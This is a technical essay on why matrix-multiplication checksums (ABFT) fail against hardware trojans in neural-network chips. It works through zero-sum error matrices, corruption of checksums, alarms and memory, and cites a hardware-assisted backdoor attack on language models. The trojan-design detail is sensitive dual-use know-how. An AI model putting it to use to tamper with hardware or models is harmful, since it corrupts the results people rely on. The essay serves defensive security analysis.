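# Why matrix-multiplication checksums fail against adversaries who know the checking scheme

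## What matrix checksums do and what a hardware trojan is

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) lets a computer check its own matrix multiplications. Before multiplying, the computer adds a row of sums to one matrix and a column of sums to the other. The product then includes its own row and column sums, called checksums, and an error shows up as a mismatch between a checksum and the sum of its entries. Huang and Abraham designed the method for accidental faults in arrays of processors (*Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, 1984), and engineers now adapt it to chips for neural networks.

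A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture that stays inactive until a trigger condition occurs. Like an accidental fault, it can make a matrix multiplication produce wrong results, but an attacker chooses the errors and may take the checksums into account.

### Why chips need to check a multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product C is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the other three entries are 22, 43 and 50. The product of two n×n matrices has n² entries, each of which takes n multiplications, so the work grows as n³.

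A neural network consists of layers, and each layer mainly multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights fixed by training. *FlashQuant* (2026) reports that these multiplications account for most of the arithmetic and running time in language models. Chip makers design their hardware for them. The matrix unit in Google's recent AI chips is a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulators, circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Such grids supply most of the chip's computing power, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*.

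Hardware like this sometimes returns a wrong number without signaling an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. Khosla (2026) writes in *Calibrating the Checksum* that Google traced cases of it to manufacturing defects in processor cores, that Meta found it across its fleet of machines, and that both companies saw it more often than software engineers expect. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch these errors because they arise in the arithmetic, before the result is stored. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) point out in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* that training a large model increases the risk, because a single run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks and each step builds on the one before, so one wrong value affects everything that follows.

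One could run every multiplication on three copies of the hardware and take the majority result. This method works for any computation but triples the hardware. ABFT adds far less overhead, though it is limited to certain matrix operations.

### The encoding, on a small example

Take A and B as above. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and this pair becomes a third row of A. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, which become a third column of B. The chip multiplies the enlarged matrices in the ordinary way:

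$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6&11\\7&8&15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22&41\\43&50&93\\62&72&134\end{pmatrix}$$

The true product C is in the top left corner. The row sums of C, 41 (19 + 22) and 93 (43 + 50), are to its right. The column sums, 62 and 72, are below it, and the total of all four entries, 134, is in the bottom right corner. Huang and Abraham call this larger matrix a full checksum matrix.

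The chip gets the 41 by multiplying the first row of A by the row sums of B, 1×11 + 2×15, rather than by adding 19 and 22. Both methods give the same answer because multiplication distributes over addition. In general, (AB)e = A(Be), where e is a column of ones, so summing the rows of the product gives the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B. The same holds for columns. The check computes each sum both ways and compares the results. The column of ones is the check vector, the list of weights a check uses to combine the entries of a row or column. In this plain version, every weight is 1. On a healthy chip, the two results match exactly for whole numbers but can differ slightly for floating-point numbers because of rounding, so a practical check has to allow small mismatches.

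Now suppose a fault flips one bit in the last entry of C, so the chip returns 58 instead of 50. (In binary, 50 is 110010 and 58 is 111010.) The second row now adds up to 43 + 58 = 101, but its checksum is 93. The second column adds up to 22 + 58 = 80, but its checksum is 72. The first row and first column still match their checksums. The error must therefore be in the entry where the second row and second column cross, which is the 58. Both sums are too high by 8, so the correct value is 58 − 8 = 50.

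The error matrix E is the returned product minus the true product. Here, E has an 8 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the result is correct, every entry of E is zero.

The fault might also corrupt a checksum. If the 93 comes out as 95, the second row fails its comparison, and so does the column of row sums, because 41 + 95 no longer equals 134. The bad row and the bad column cross at the checksum, so the entries of C are correct, and the chip can replace the 95 with the row sum it has just computed.

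Huang and Abraham proved that this always works for a single wrong entry. Any two valid full checksum matrices of the same size differ in at least four places, so a matrix with one wrong entry is closer to the correct matrix than to any other valid one. They also stated that this guarantee does not cover several wrong entries at once, because the errors can cancel each other in the sums.

Designers who need only to detect errors, not locate or correct them, can drop part of the scheme. Khosla studies a version that compares only the row sums, Ce against A(Be). In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) compare only the sum of all the entries in C. In the small example, that means computing 4×11 + 6×15 = 134 from the column sums of A and the row sums of B, then comparing the result with 19 + 22 + 43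 + 50.

### What the 1984 fault model assumes

The check's effectiveness depends on which faults can occur, and Huang and Abraham stated their assumptions. A faulty module, such as one processor in an array, can output any wrong values, as long as other modules can still read each bit as a clear 0 or 1. At most one module is faulty within a given period, and that period is reasonably short compared with the average time between failures. They considered this reasonable if periodic testing finds failures that have not yet shown up. They relied on other existing codes to protect memory and the wires between processors.

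The first assumption allows a faulty processor to produce any output. The proof depends mainly on the limit to one faulty module. In the array they describe, each processor computes exactly one entry of the full checksum matrix, so one faulty processor means one wrong entry, and the proof applies. They also had the processors in the next row add up each row of the result, so that a faulty processor could not mask its own error by getting the sum wrong as well.

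The guarantee no longer holds if a single processor computes the whole product, because one defect may then corrupt every entry. Huang and Abraham offer a probability instead. To derive it, they also assume that the defect makes d consecutive bits of the output unreliable and that the values of those bits are random.

Each row of the full checksum matrix has n + 1 entries. Whatever the errors in n of them add up to, the row passes its comparison only if the error in the remaining entry exactly cancels their sum. If d bits of that entry are unreliable and take random values, they produce that error with a probability of at most $2^{-d}$. All n + 1 rows must pass for the errors to go undetected, so the probabilities multiply. In the worst case, a single unreliable bit (d = 1), the probability that the errors go undetected is at most $2^{-(n+1)}$.

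| n | Errors undetected, at most | Errors detected, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 in 16 | 93.75% |
| 5 | 1 in 64 | 98.4375% |
| 9 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.90234% |
| 15 | 1 in 65,536 | 99.99847% |
| 20 | 1 in 2,097,152 | 99.99995% |

For the 2-by-2 example, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 miss in 8, which is poor. But matrices in neural networks have hundreds or thousands of rows, which makes the bound negligible. The derivation relies on randomness both to make an exact cancellation within one row unlikely and to make the rows independent, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. The exponent n + 1 comes from this independence, which therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the bound.

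This coverage requires little extra hardware or time. An array for n-by-n matrices has n² processors, and the checksums need 2n + 1 more, roughly 2/n of the original number. For a 256-by-256 grid, that is 513 more processors on top of 65,536, or 0.8 percent. Huang and Abraham put the time for the comparisons at $2k\log_2(n)/n$ of the matrix multiplication time, where k is the time of one addition divided by the time of one multiplication. At n = 256, this is about 6 percent if the two operations take equally long, and less if additions are faster. Both ratios shrink towards zero as the matrices grow.

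Later designs also had low overhead. Bal, Mummidi and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Architecture for Tiled Matrix Multiplication*, added column checksums to two matrix units that they had modelled on what Intel had disclosed about the matrix unit in its server processors. The checksums increased area by 1.5 and 1.8 percent and added one clock cycle. The researchers then flipped a random bit in a random element of the unit, over 1,000 inputs, and the check caught every error and raised no false alarms. This result was almost guaranteed with whole numbers, because there was no second error to cancel out a single wrong entry.

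Research on these checksums also still assumes that faults are accidental. Titopoulos and colleagues say their checker is for random hardware faults, and they tested it by flipping bits in randomly chosen registers at random moments. The checker missed at most about half a percent of the flips. The threat model of Napolean and colleagues covers flipped bits, stuck wires and corrupted words in the arithmetic. They assume that the stored inputs are correct and that recomputing an entry on the same chip will show whether it is wrong. These choices are sensible for worn or defective silicon, but nobody in this line of work was trying to detect sabotage.

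### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, and the payload is the harmful effect that follows. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria et al., 2026) uses these standard definitions. A trigger may be a rare combination of signals at one moment, or a sequence of events over many clock cycles, which the trojan's circuitry tracks with a counter or something similar. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves normally. Ordinary tests tend to miss trojans because a test can only reveal a fault that is active during the test, and the trojan's designer picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to produce.

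A hardware trojan can be inserted at many points in a chip's design and manufacture. Usually one company designs a modern chip, others supply ready-made blocks of circuitry or the design software, and a foundry, often abroad, manufactures it. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, note that any of these companies may have a motive to tamper. The change can be tiny. Saravanan and colleagues hid trojans inside standard cells, the small prefabricated logic elements that design software assembles into a chip. In an encryption circuit of about 160,000 gates, 20 altered cells added 0.05 percent to the area. Up to 100,000 random test inputs failed to expose them. Several of other researchers' detection methods also failed, because they inspect the circuit plan, which looked the same as before.

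Researchers have also built such trojans into hardware for neural networks. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put one into an accelerator, a chip specialised for running these networks. The accelerator's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 92.96 to 10.12 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while its speed stayed close to normal.

A hardware trojan does not fit the 1984 fault model well. The model assumes at most one faulty module, which is reasonable for wear and defects because they occur in scattered places. But someone who alters a standard cell or a block of the design alters every copy of it on the chip, and all the copies can misbehave at the same moment. The model also relies on periodic testing to find hidden failures, but a trojan's designer chooses its trigger to escape testing. The resulting errors need not be random, since the designer can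 decide which entries of C to change and by how much, or can have the trojan change the checksums along with them.

The security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes an *error detection code* as redundant bits "designed to detect unintentional changes in the data". It describes a checksum that depends on a secret key as meant to reveal "both accidental errors and intentional modifications". The row and column sums of ABFT involve no secret, so anyone who has read the 1984 paper can compute them, including the person who designs the trojan. The figure of 99.99995 percent is a probability over random bits, so it does not apply to errors which that person chooses.

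## Finding the errors a published checksum cannot see

An attacker who wants a wrong product to pass the row and column checks needs an error matrix E that changes none of the sums being compared. If the chip returns C + E, the row check compares (C + E)e with A(Be). Since A(Be) equals Ce, the two sides differ by Ee. The row comparisons therefore all pass exactly when every row of E adds up to zero. By the same subtraction, every column of E must also add up to zero for the column comparisons to pass.

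A and B have dropped out of this condition. Whether an error passes depends on the error alone, so a trojan's designer can choose E long before anyone loads a matrix into the chip, and the trojan need not read the data it corrupts. (All this takes the checksums themselves to be correct. A trojan that changes them along with the data has even more errors to choose from.)

The 2-by-2 product from the earlier example shows how little it takes:

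$$\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}10&-10\\-10&10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}29&12\\33&60\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows still add up to 41 and 93, and the columns to 62 and 72. Suppose these numbers are scores from the last layer of a classifier, with a row for each of two pictures and a column for each of two classes. The true scores put the first picture in the second class, 22 to 19. The altered scores put it in the first class, 29 to 12, while the second picture keeps its class. An error of 2 instead of 10 would also move the first picture to the first class, because its row would become 21 and 20.

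### Counting the undetectable errors

In the 2-by-2 case, the attacker can choose only one number. Once the top left entry of E is 10, the row and column sums determine the other three. In an n-by-n matrix, the attacker can choose every entry in the top left block of n − 1 rows and n − 1 columns. The last entry of each row must then cancel the rest of its row, and the last entry of each column must cancel the rest of its column. The bottom right corner has the same value whether it is computed from its row or its column. The undetectable errors therefore form a space of dimension (n − 1)², the number of entries the attacker can choose freely.

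The sums impose 2n conditions on E, but one is redundant because the row sums and the column sums both add up to the total of all entries. The 2n − 1 independent conditions leave a space of undetectable errors with dimension n² − (2n − 1) = (n − 1)². For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in Khosla's tests, the sums constrain only 8,191 of 16,777,216 dimensions. An attacker can give every entry outside one row and one column any value, then use that row and column to balance the sums.

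The same procedure works for any linear check, meaning one that compares weighted sums of the entries. Each comparison gives a condition on E, and the dimension of the blind spot is n² minus the number of independent conditions (the rank, in linear algebra). Every nonzero E that satisfies all the conditions is a working attack. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) analyse the 1984 scheme this way in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* and find a rank of 3 for 2-by-2 matrices, which leaves a blind spot of one dimension out of four.

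In the example from Ji and colleagues, though, the error is accidental. A memory fault exchanges the two columns of a product, so the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6) become (6, 5) and (6, 7). Exchanging columns never changes the row sums. The column sums also stay the same here, but only because both columns add up to 12. If the columns had unequal sums, the check would have caught the fault. Ji and colleagues note that address errors commonly cause such exchanges in memory, so even hardware that no one has tampered with could occasionally produce an error the check cannot detect.

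Checks that compare fewer sums miss more errors. If the chip compares only row sums, as in the version Khosla studied, the attacker can swap two scores within a single row without changing the rest of the matrix. If it compares only the total of all entries, any two errors that cancel will go undetected. When rounding is involved, making fewer comparisons can also cause a check to miss accidental errors. Khosla first reduced all the row comparisons to a single number, and in 1,800 tests that check caught none of the flipped sign bits or mantissa bits (the bits that hold a number's digits). With a separate comparison for each row, it caught 155 of 200 single sign flips.

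### Why chance rarely finds them

The blind spot fills almost the whole space of errors, and yet random errors almost never fall into it. To see how both can be true, let the entries come from a field with q elements, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime q. There are $q^{n^2}$ possible error matrices, and $q^{(n-1)^2}$ of them satisfy the sums. If every error matrix is equally likely, one passes with probability

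$$\frac{q^{(n-1)^2}}{q^{n^2}}=q^{-(2n-1)}$$

For n = 2 and q = 251, roughly the range of one byte, the probability is 1 in 15,813,251. At n = 4,096 the exponent is 8,191, and even with q = 2 the probability has more than 2,400 zeros after the decimal point. The same count holds for 32-bit integers that wrap around when they overflow, because filling in the last row and column takes only addition and subtraction.

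Each independent condition divides the probability that a random error passes by q, however many dimensions remain unconstrained. Going from 2-by-2 to 3-by-3 matrices raises the number of passing errors from q to q⁴ but lowers the chance that a uniformly random error is one of them from q⁻³ to q⁻⁵. The 1984 scheme is therefore less likely to miss such errors as matrices grow. Ji and colleagues argue that it will miss faults in many circumstances when matrices are large, because the number of undetectable patterns grows with n. Their worry is justified for faults with a regular structure, like the exchanged columns, and above all for sabotage. An attacker who picks E from the solutions passes the check with probability 1. A single undetectable error is enough for this, and the extra dimensions let the attacker decide what the wrong result will be.

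### The loops in the 1984 paper

Huang and Abraham had already described these patterns. Any two different valid checksum matrices differ in at least four places, a number called the minimum distance. The difference between two such matrices is also a valid checksum matrix, so the smallest undetectable error has four wrong entries. One wrong entry in a row requires a second to restore the row's sum, and each of those two requires another in its own column. The four entries form a rectangle with alternating signs at its corners, like the four tens above.

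Longer patterns work as well. Huang and Abraham drew the matrix as a chessboard, marked the squares with wrong entries, and joined marked squares that share a row or a column. They called a closed path of this kind a loop and warned that errors along one may mask each other. The masking happens if the errors alternate between +t and −t at each turn, as in this loop of six:

$$\begin{pmatrix}t&-t&0\\0&t&-t\\-t&0&t\end{pmatrix}$$

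Huang and Abraham then asked how many entries of the result one processor may safely compute. They proved that any 2n squares of an n-by-n board contain a loop. Their proof deletes rows and columns with at most one marked square and counts what is left, but counting dimensions is quicker. Errors in 2n entries are 2n unknowns, and the sums impose only 2n − 1 independent conditions on them, so a nonzero solution always exists. A processor that computes 2n or more entries can therefore always produce an undetectable error, so an n-by-n checksum matrix (where n includes the row and column of sums) needs at least n²/(2n − 1) processors, rounded up. This minimum is three for a 5-by-5 matrix and four for a 6-by-6 one, and they showed how to assign the entries so that it suffices.

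Four entries make a loop if they form a rectangle, so staying below 2n entries isn't enough. Suppose a grid of 256 by 256 processors computes a 4,096-by-4,096 product in square tiles, with each processor computing the same position in every tile. Each processor then computes only 256 entries, but they are evenly spaced in rows and columns, so many sets of four form rectangles. For large matrices, Huang and Abraham proposed either giving each tile its own sums or shifting the inputs by a row or column from tile to tile, so that one processor's results never share a row or a column.

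Both remedies ensure that no single processor computes a loop. Neither helps if four processors compute one corner each and all four contain the trojan. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015), a design for detecting trojans while a chip runs, rejects the single-fault assumption for the same reason. If one attacker has altered every processor, the theorem applies as if a single processor computed the whole matrix.

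The altered processors would not have to exchange any data. Each could add t to its entry if its row and column numbers have an even sum, and subtract t otherwise. When n is even, the errors in every row and column add up to zero, although every entry of the product is wrong. The attacker does need a common trigger and a way for each processor to determine its position, such as address bits. If every processor added t, the row and column sums would expose the errors.

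### Adding more published sums

To catch more simultaneous faults, engineers usually add checksums. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes the standard method of computing several checksum rows and columns, each from a different linear combination of the data. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) uses two check vectors on each side, one all ones and the other the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a row contains one error of size δ in position j, the plain sum is off by δ and the weighted sum by jδ, so dividing the second mismatch by the first gives the position.

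An attacker now has to satisfy two conditions per row. The errors (1, −2, 1) do it, since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and 1×1 − 2×2 + 3×1 = 0. Using the same pattern down the columns gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which passes all four sets of sums, at any scale and in any three consecutive rows and columns of a larger matrix. The second pair of vectors has raised the number of wrong entries the attacker needs from four to nine.

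With k independent check vectors on each side, every row of E must meet k conditions, which leaves n − k dimensions along the rows, and the same holds down the columns. The undetectable errors then have dimension (n − k)². For n = 4,096:

| Published sums compared | Dimensions constrained | Dimensions left undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Total of all entries only | 1 | 16,777,215 |
| Row sums only | 4,096 | 16,773,120 |
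| Row and column sums (k = 1) | 8,191 | 16,769,025 |
| k = 2 | 16,380 | 16,760,836 |
| k = 64 | 520,192 | 16,257,024 |
| k = 2,048 | 12,582,912 | 4,194,304 |

Even with 2,048 vectors on each side, undetectable errors still span a quarter of the dimensions of the error space. Ruling them all out takes n² independent conditions, which, as Ji and colleagues remark, amounts to checking every element of C. Changing the weights doesn't help either. If the published weights are 3 and 5 instead of ones, the attacker replaces (1, −1) with (5, −3), and the weighted sum of the errors is still zero.

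Extra sums help against accidental errors. Brent, Luk and Anfinson show in *Checksum Schemes for Fault Tolerant Systolic Computing* that suitably independent weights give a distance of d + 1, and that a check can then determine the exact number of errors if there are at most d/2. Accidental errors go undetected only if there are many of them in exactly the right proportions. But an attacker who knows the k vectors on each side can always evade the check with (k + 1)² wrong entries.

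The second sum in V-ABFT also gives an attacker a new way to corrupt a result. In the procedure Gao and colleagues describe, a mismatch in the plain row sum signals an error, and the weighted sum only locates it. They derive the correction for at most one error per row. Suppose a row should be (10, 20, 30) and a trojan adds 3 to the first and third entries. The plain sum is off by 6 and the weighted sum by 12, so the formula places the error at position 2, which is correct. The correction subtracts 6 there and leaves (13, 14, 33). All three entries are now wrong, but the row satisfies both sums because the errors are a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Column sums would still reveal a problem if the design also compares them.

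### Parity, CRC and codes against tampering

Row and column sums are one case of a linear code, in which adding two valid codewords always gives another. *Lecture 16*, from Karpovsky's course notes on secure hardware (2018), explains that adding any valid codeword therefore produces an undetectable error. A code for k-bit messages has 2ᵏ codewords, counting zero. Parity, which appends a bit to make the number of ones even, misses every error that flips an even number of bits. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), common in networks and storage, treats the data as a polynomial and appends the remainder after division by a published polynomial. It misses every error that is a multiple of that polynomial. Wu and colleagues describe a hardware case in which a chip predicts the parity of its outputs or the number of ones in them. A trojan can evade either check by flipping bits so that the number of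 ones stays the same.

A nonlinear code does somewhat better. Taubin and Karpovsky (2004), in *New Class of Nonlinear Systematic Error Detecting Codes*, measure an error by the fraction of codewords for which it goes undetected, and construct codes that keep the worst such fraction as low as possible. For a linear code the worst fraction is 1. Karpovsky's lecture gives an example with two message bits, a and b, and a third bit equal to a × b instead of their parity. With parity, flipping b and the third bit together always goes undetected. With the nonlinear code, it goes undetected only when a is 1, which is half the time if the message is random. But an attacker who knows a can wait until it is 1 and succeed every time, and someone who supplies the chip's inputs may well know a.

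Cryptographers have found a way to remove this dependence on luck. In *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing*, Cramer, Dodis and colleagues consider a storage device whose contents an attacker cannot read but can change by adding any offset. An algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) code encodes a message so that, for every message and every offset, the altered contents decode to a different message with probability at most δ. The offset corresponds to the error matrix E, and the attacker may know both the code and the message.

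No code with a single fixed encoding per message can meet this standard. The attacker subtracts the true message's encoding from another message's encoding and adds the difference to the true encoding, which turns it into the other valid one. Shao and Mishima (2026), in *Cyclotomy, External Difference Families, and Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes*, state the general bound, which they credit to Paterson and Stinson. If a message has m possible encodings, an attacker who knows the message succeeds with probability at least 1/m. A product matrix has only one set of row and column sums, so m = 1 and the attacker always succeeds. Because the sums are linear, the same offset works for every message, so the attacker doesn't need to know the message.

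AMD codes therefore add randomness. In the simplest one that Cramer and colleagues discuss, a number s is encoded as the triple (s, x, xs), where x is a fresh random element of a field with q elements. To turn s into s + 1 while leaving x alone, the attacker must add x to the last entry, and the chance of guessing x is 1/q. Changing x as well does not improve the odds. Their more flexible construction adds fewer than 300 bits to a one-megabyte message and has a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. They prove that the minimum is about 256 bits, twice the 128 bits of security.

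All of this depends on the attacker not seeing x. *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters* (Aggarwal, Kazana and Obremski, 2025) examines what happens when part of the encoding leaks. If the message makes up a fraction κ of the codeword and the attacker can learn any fraction ρ of the codeword's information, a secure code for arbitrary messages requires 2ρ + κ < 1. For a 256-by-256 product with row and column sums, κ is about 0.992. An AMD code with the same κ could tolerate a leak of less than 0.4 percent of the codeword's information. A trojan in the circuits that compute or carry the codeword may be able to read all of it, including x, and can then calculate an offset that passes the check.

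## Tracing where a trojan can act around the check

Zero-sum errors pass the check even if every checksum is correct and the comparison works as designed. But a trojan can also corrupt the checksums, the comparison, or the data before or after the comparison. The attacker can then choose from a larger set of errors, and in some places can use any error.

Wu and colleagues describe the general arrangement behind such checks. A main circuit computes a result, and a second circuit, the predictor, uses the same inputs to compute a property the result should have. The checker derives that property from the actual result and compares it with the prediction. In ABFT, the property is the set of row and column sums, and the predictor is the circuitry that computes the checksums.

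Wu and colleagues give three reasons why this kind of check, designed to detect faults, fails against trojans. First, fault detection mostly targets single random errors, whereas an attacker can choose several that cancel. One of their examples is a check for Fourier transform circuits, which split a signal into frequencies. The check compares sums of squares, so a trojan can reorder the outputs in any way without causing a mismatch. Second, an attacker who can work out what the predictor computes can change its output to match the altered result. Third, fault detection assumes that only one of the main circuit, the predictor and the checker is faulty at a time, but an attacker may have altered all of them.

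### Before the chip takes the sums

Suppose a trojan in the memory controller changes the 7 in B to a 9 before the chip adds up the rows of B. The second row sum becomes 17 instead of 15, and the chip computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6&11\\9&8&17\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}23&22&45\\51&50&101\\74&72&146\end{pmatrix}$$

Every comparison passes, because this is the correct product of A and the altered B, and the predictor used the same altered B. If the entries are again the scores of two pictures for two classes, both pictures have moved from the second class to the first. The errors in C are 4 and 8, both in the first column, so they go undetected even though the rows and columns of E do not all add up to zero.

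ABFT assumes that the inputs are correct when the chip encodes them. For memory and wiring, Huang and Abraham relied on codes such as Hamming codes. These codes are linear and public, so a trojan that writes a 9 can also write the matching parity bits.

At least one published attack works at this point in the path. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), an altered accelerator overwrites a few of the values entering a multiplication in a language model. Weights that the attacker edited beforehand then turn those values into the attacker's chosen response. A chip that computed its checksums after the overwrite would find no mismatch.

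To close the gap, someone has to tie the check to the original input. The owner of a neural network can add up the rows of B once, on a trusted machine, and supply the sums 11 and 15 with the weights. The altered product then fails, because its rows add up to 45 and 101 while the predicted sums are 41 and 93. But the attacker can respond by also changing the 8 in B to a 6, so that the second row still adds up to 15. The product becomes

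$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\9&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}23&18\\51&42\end{pmatrix}$$

and its rows add up to 41 and 93, as predicted. Its columns add up to 74 and 60, which also match, because the chip predicts the column sums by multiplying the column sums of A by the altered B. Published sums thus protect the input no better than they protect the product. A cryptographic hash would work here. It is a short value computed from the data, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same value.

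The hash has to cover the bytes that the multiplication uses. Checking a weight file when it loads is not enough, as the security firm Eclypsium and the chip maker NVIDIA demonstrated in October 2026. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a sufficiently privileged component can alter weights in memory after normal verification. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that Eclypsium counts firmware, memory controllers and input/output devices among the components that control a running model. Eclypsium and NVIDIA's research concerns compromised infrastructure in general, but a trojan in a memory controller would have the same kind of access.

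### In the array that computes data and sums

In the 1984 layout, one array of processors computes both the entries of C and the checksums. Suppose a trojan there adds 10 to the top left entry, to its row sum, to its column sum and to the total:

$$\begin{pmatrix}19&22&41\\43&50&93\\62&72&134\end{pmatrix}\longrightarrow\begin{pmatrix}29&22&51\\43&50&93\\72&72&144\end{pmatrix}$$

All the comparisons pass. C contains only one wrong entry, but the full checksum matrix contains four, the fewest entries in which two valid full checksum matrices can differ.

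An attacker who controls the checksums can use any error matrix E. The trojan adds the row sums of E to the row checksums, the column sums of E to the column checksums, and the total of E to the corner. The attacker can compute these numbers in advance, so the trojan still doesn't need to read the data. Undetectable errors now span all n² dimensions instead of (n − 1)².

Wu and colleagues consider attackers who look for identical pieces of circuitry in the main circuit and the predictor, then flip the outputs of both. Matching changes can also occur without this search. In the team's simulations of a Fourier transform circuit, the 1 percent of logic trojans that escaped detection had changed the result and the prediction consistently.

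Computing the predicted sums in circuits that the trojan cannot reach prevents it from changing the result and the predicted sums together. Wu and colleagues have design software process the main circuit and the checking circuits separately, so that no tool ever has the complete design. The check can also run on separate hardware. The check still misses errors that sum to zero, which span nearly all the dimensions of the error space when matrices are large. Separation therefore helps little unless the checksum weights are also secret.

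### At the comparison and the alarm

In the earlier example, a bit flip turned 50 into 58. If a trojan holds the alarm wire at "no error", the mismatch still exists in the chip, but no alarm reaches the rest of the system, so the attacker no longer needs to balance any sums.

To catch faults in the checker itself, Huang and Abraham used totally self-checking comparators in an array for band matrices, whose nonzero entries lie near the diagonal. A defect in such a comparator eventually produces a recognisably invalid output. Wu and colleagues object that a trojan can instead produce the valid output for "no error".

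Their own solution is an alarm signal whose "no error" value constantly changes. Each chip contains a linear-feedback shift register, a row of one-bit cells whose contents shift one place every clock cycle while feedback connections supply new bits. The sequence looks random, but anyone who knows the starting contents and the connections can reproduce it. The owner sets both after manufacture. A 64-cell register has about 10¹⁷ suitable feedback patterns, too many for the attacker to guess.

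In each cycle, a checker that finds no mismatch outputs the bits currently at fixed positions in the register. Any other output signals an attack. A separate chip, the error monitor, runs an identical register and compares the bits at those positions with the checker's output. Wu and colleagues propose having a trusted foundry make the monitor, using older technology if necessary. If the signal has three bits, a trojan that holds the wires constant matches the expected value in only about one cycle in eight, so the monitor soon detects it. A truly random signal would be even harder to guess, but the monitor couldn't reproduce it for comparison.

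Several checkers can share the same signal wires. Suppose the expected bits are 101. The chip combines the checkers' outputs with AND for the bits that should be 1, so a single 0 makes the result 0. It uses OR for the bit that should be 0, so a single 1 makes the result 1. If one checker sends 100, the combined signal changes even if every other checker sends 101.

The encoding protects the signal once it leaves the checker, but a trojan inside the checker could copy the register's bits to the output regardless of the comparison's result. Wu and colleagues therefore also hide the wiring of the checking circuits, using switches that the owner sets after manufacture.

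An attacker can also leave the checker intact and feed it the wrong data, which Wu and colleagues call a decoupling attack. The trojan might store an earlier valid state of the chip and send that to the checker while the main circuit produces something else. This takes at least as many extra one-bit memory cells as the design already has. Sending zeros takes less added hardware. If the product and all its checksums reach the comparator as zeros, the check passes because every comparison is 0 = 0. Wu and colleagues expect imaging of the finished chip to reveal the added transistors, but note that a foundry could hide them in place of filler cells, which only fill empty space, unless the designers make those cells easy to recognise.

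Even an alarm that arrives can do harm if the system responds as though the cause were a fault. For their band-matrix array, Huang and Abraham reason that if all the row comparisons fail, the circuitry for the row sums must be faulty. The system can then recompute those sums or ignore the mismatch. Suppose a trojan in the running example adds 10 to both entries in the first column and 20 to the sum below them:

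$$\begin{pmatrix}29&22&41\\53&50&93\\82&72&134\end{pmatrix}$$

All three rows fail and all three columns pass. Under the 1984 rule, the system replaces the row sums with 51, 103 and 154 and accepts a product that misclassifies both pictures. The rule is sound for a single faulty module, but discarding the result and recomputing it on other hardware is safer against a trojan.

### After the comparison

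Now suppose the array, the sums and the alarm all work, and the checker accepts the correct C. Before the next layer reads C from memory, a trojan changes the 19 to a 29. This changes the class assigned to the first picture, but the check doesn't detect it because it has already finished. The attack breaks the assumption that the chip uses the same value it checked.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such swaps among the attacks on a system in which a small protected module works beside an untrusted graphics processor. The module freezes the bytes it receives, checks them, and later uses those same bytes. Freezing also stops an attacker from adjusting a result after learning a random challenge. The module holds back every output until the corresponding check has passed, because a fast system might otherwise send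 out a result before finding the mismatch.

If the chip cannot freeze the data, it can move the check closer to the point of use. The next layer could add up the rows and columns again as it reads them. This would expose a lone 29, but not the four balanced tens from the earlier attack, because the sums are still public. In the design by Wu and colleagues, each chip computes check bits using a parity code hidden from the attacker and attaches them to its outputs so that the receiving chip can test them. For memory, the check bits depend on the address as well as the data, because a trojan could otherwise return a valid word from the wrong address.

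In a neural network, data is unprotected from the end of one check until the chip computes the sums for the next. Between two multiplications, the chip usually applies a function to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The row (5, −3) adds up to 2, but after this step it is (5, 0) and adds up to 5. Huang and Abraham kept matrices in memory together with their sums, which remain valid through addition, multiplication and transposition, but not through a function like this one. The chip has to compute new sums for the next layer, and if a trojan has already changed the matrix, the new sums will match the changed version. A design that checks every multiplication can therefore miss a change made between any two of them.

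### Why clean tests prove little

If an accidental error affects one run in a thousand, the chance of 5,000 clean runs in a row is below 1 percent, so a tester who sees that many can be fairly confident that the error rate is lower than one in a thousand. This inference requires the test runs to resemble the runs in use, and an attacker chooses the trigger to make them differ.

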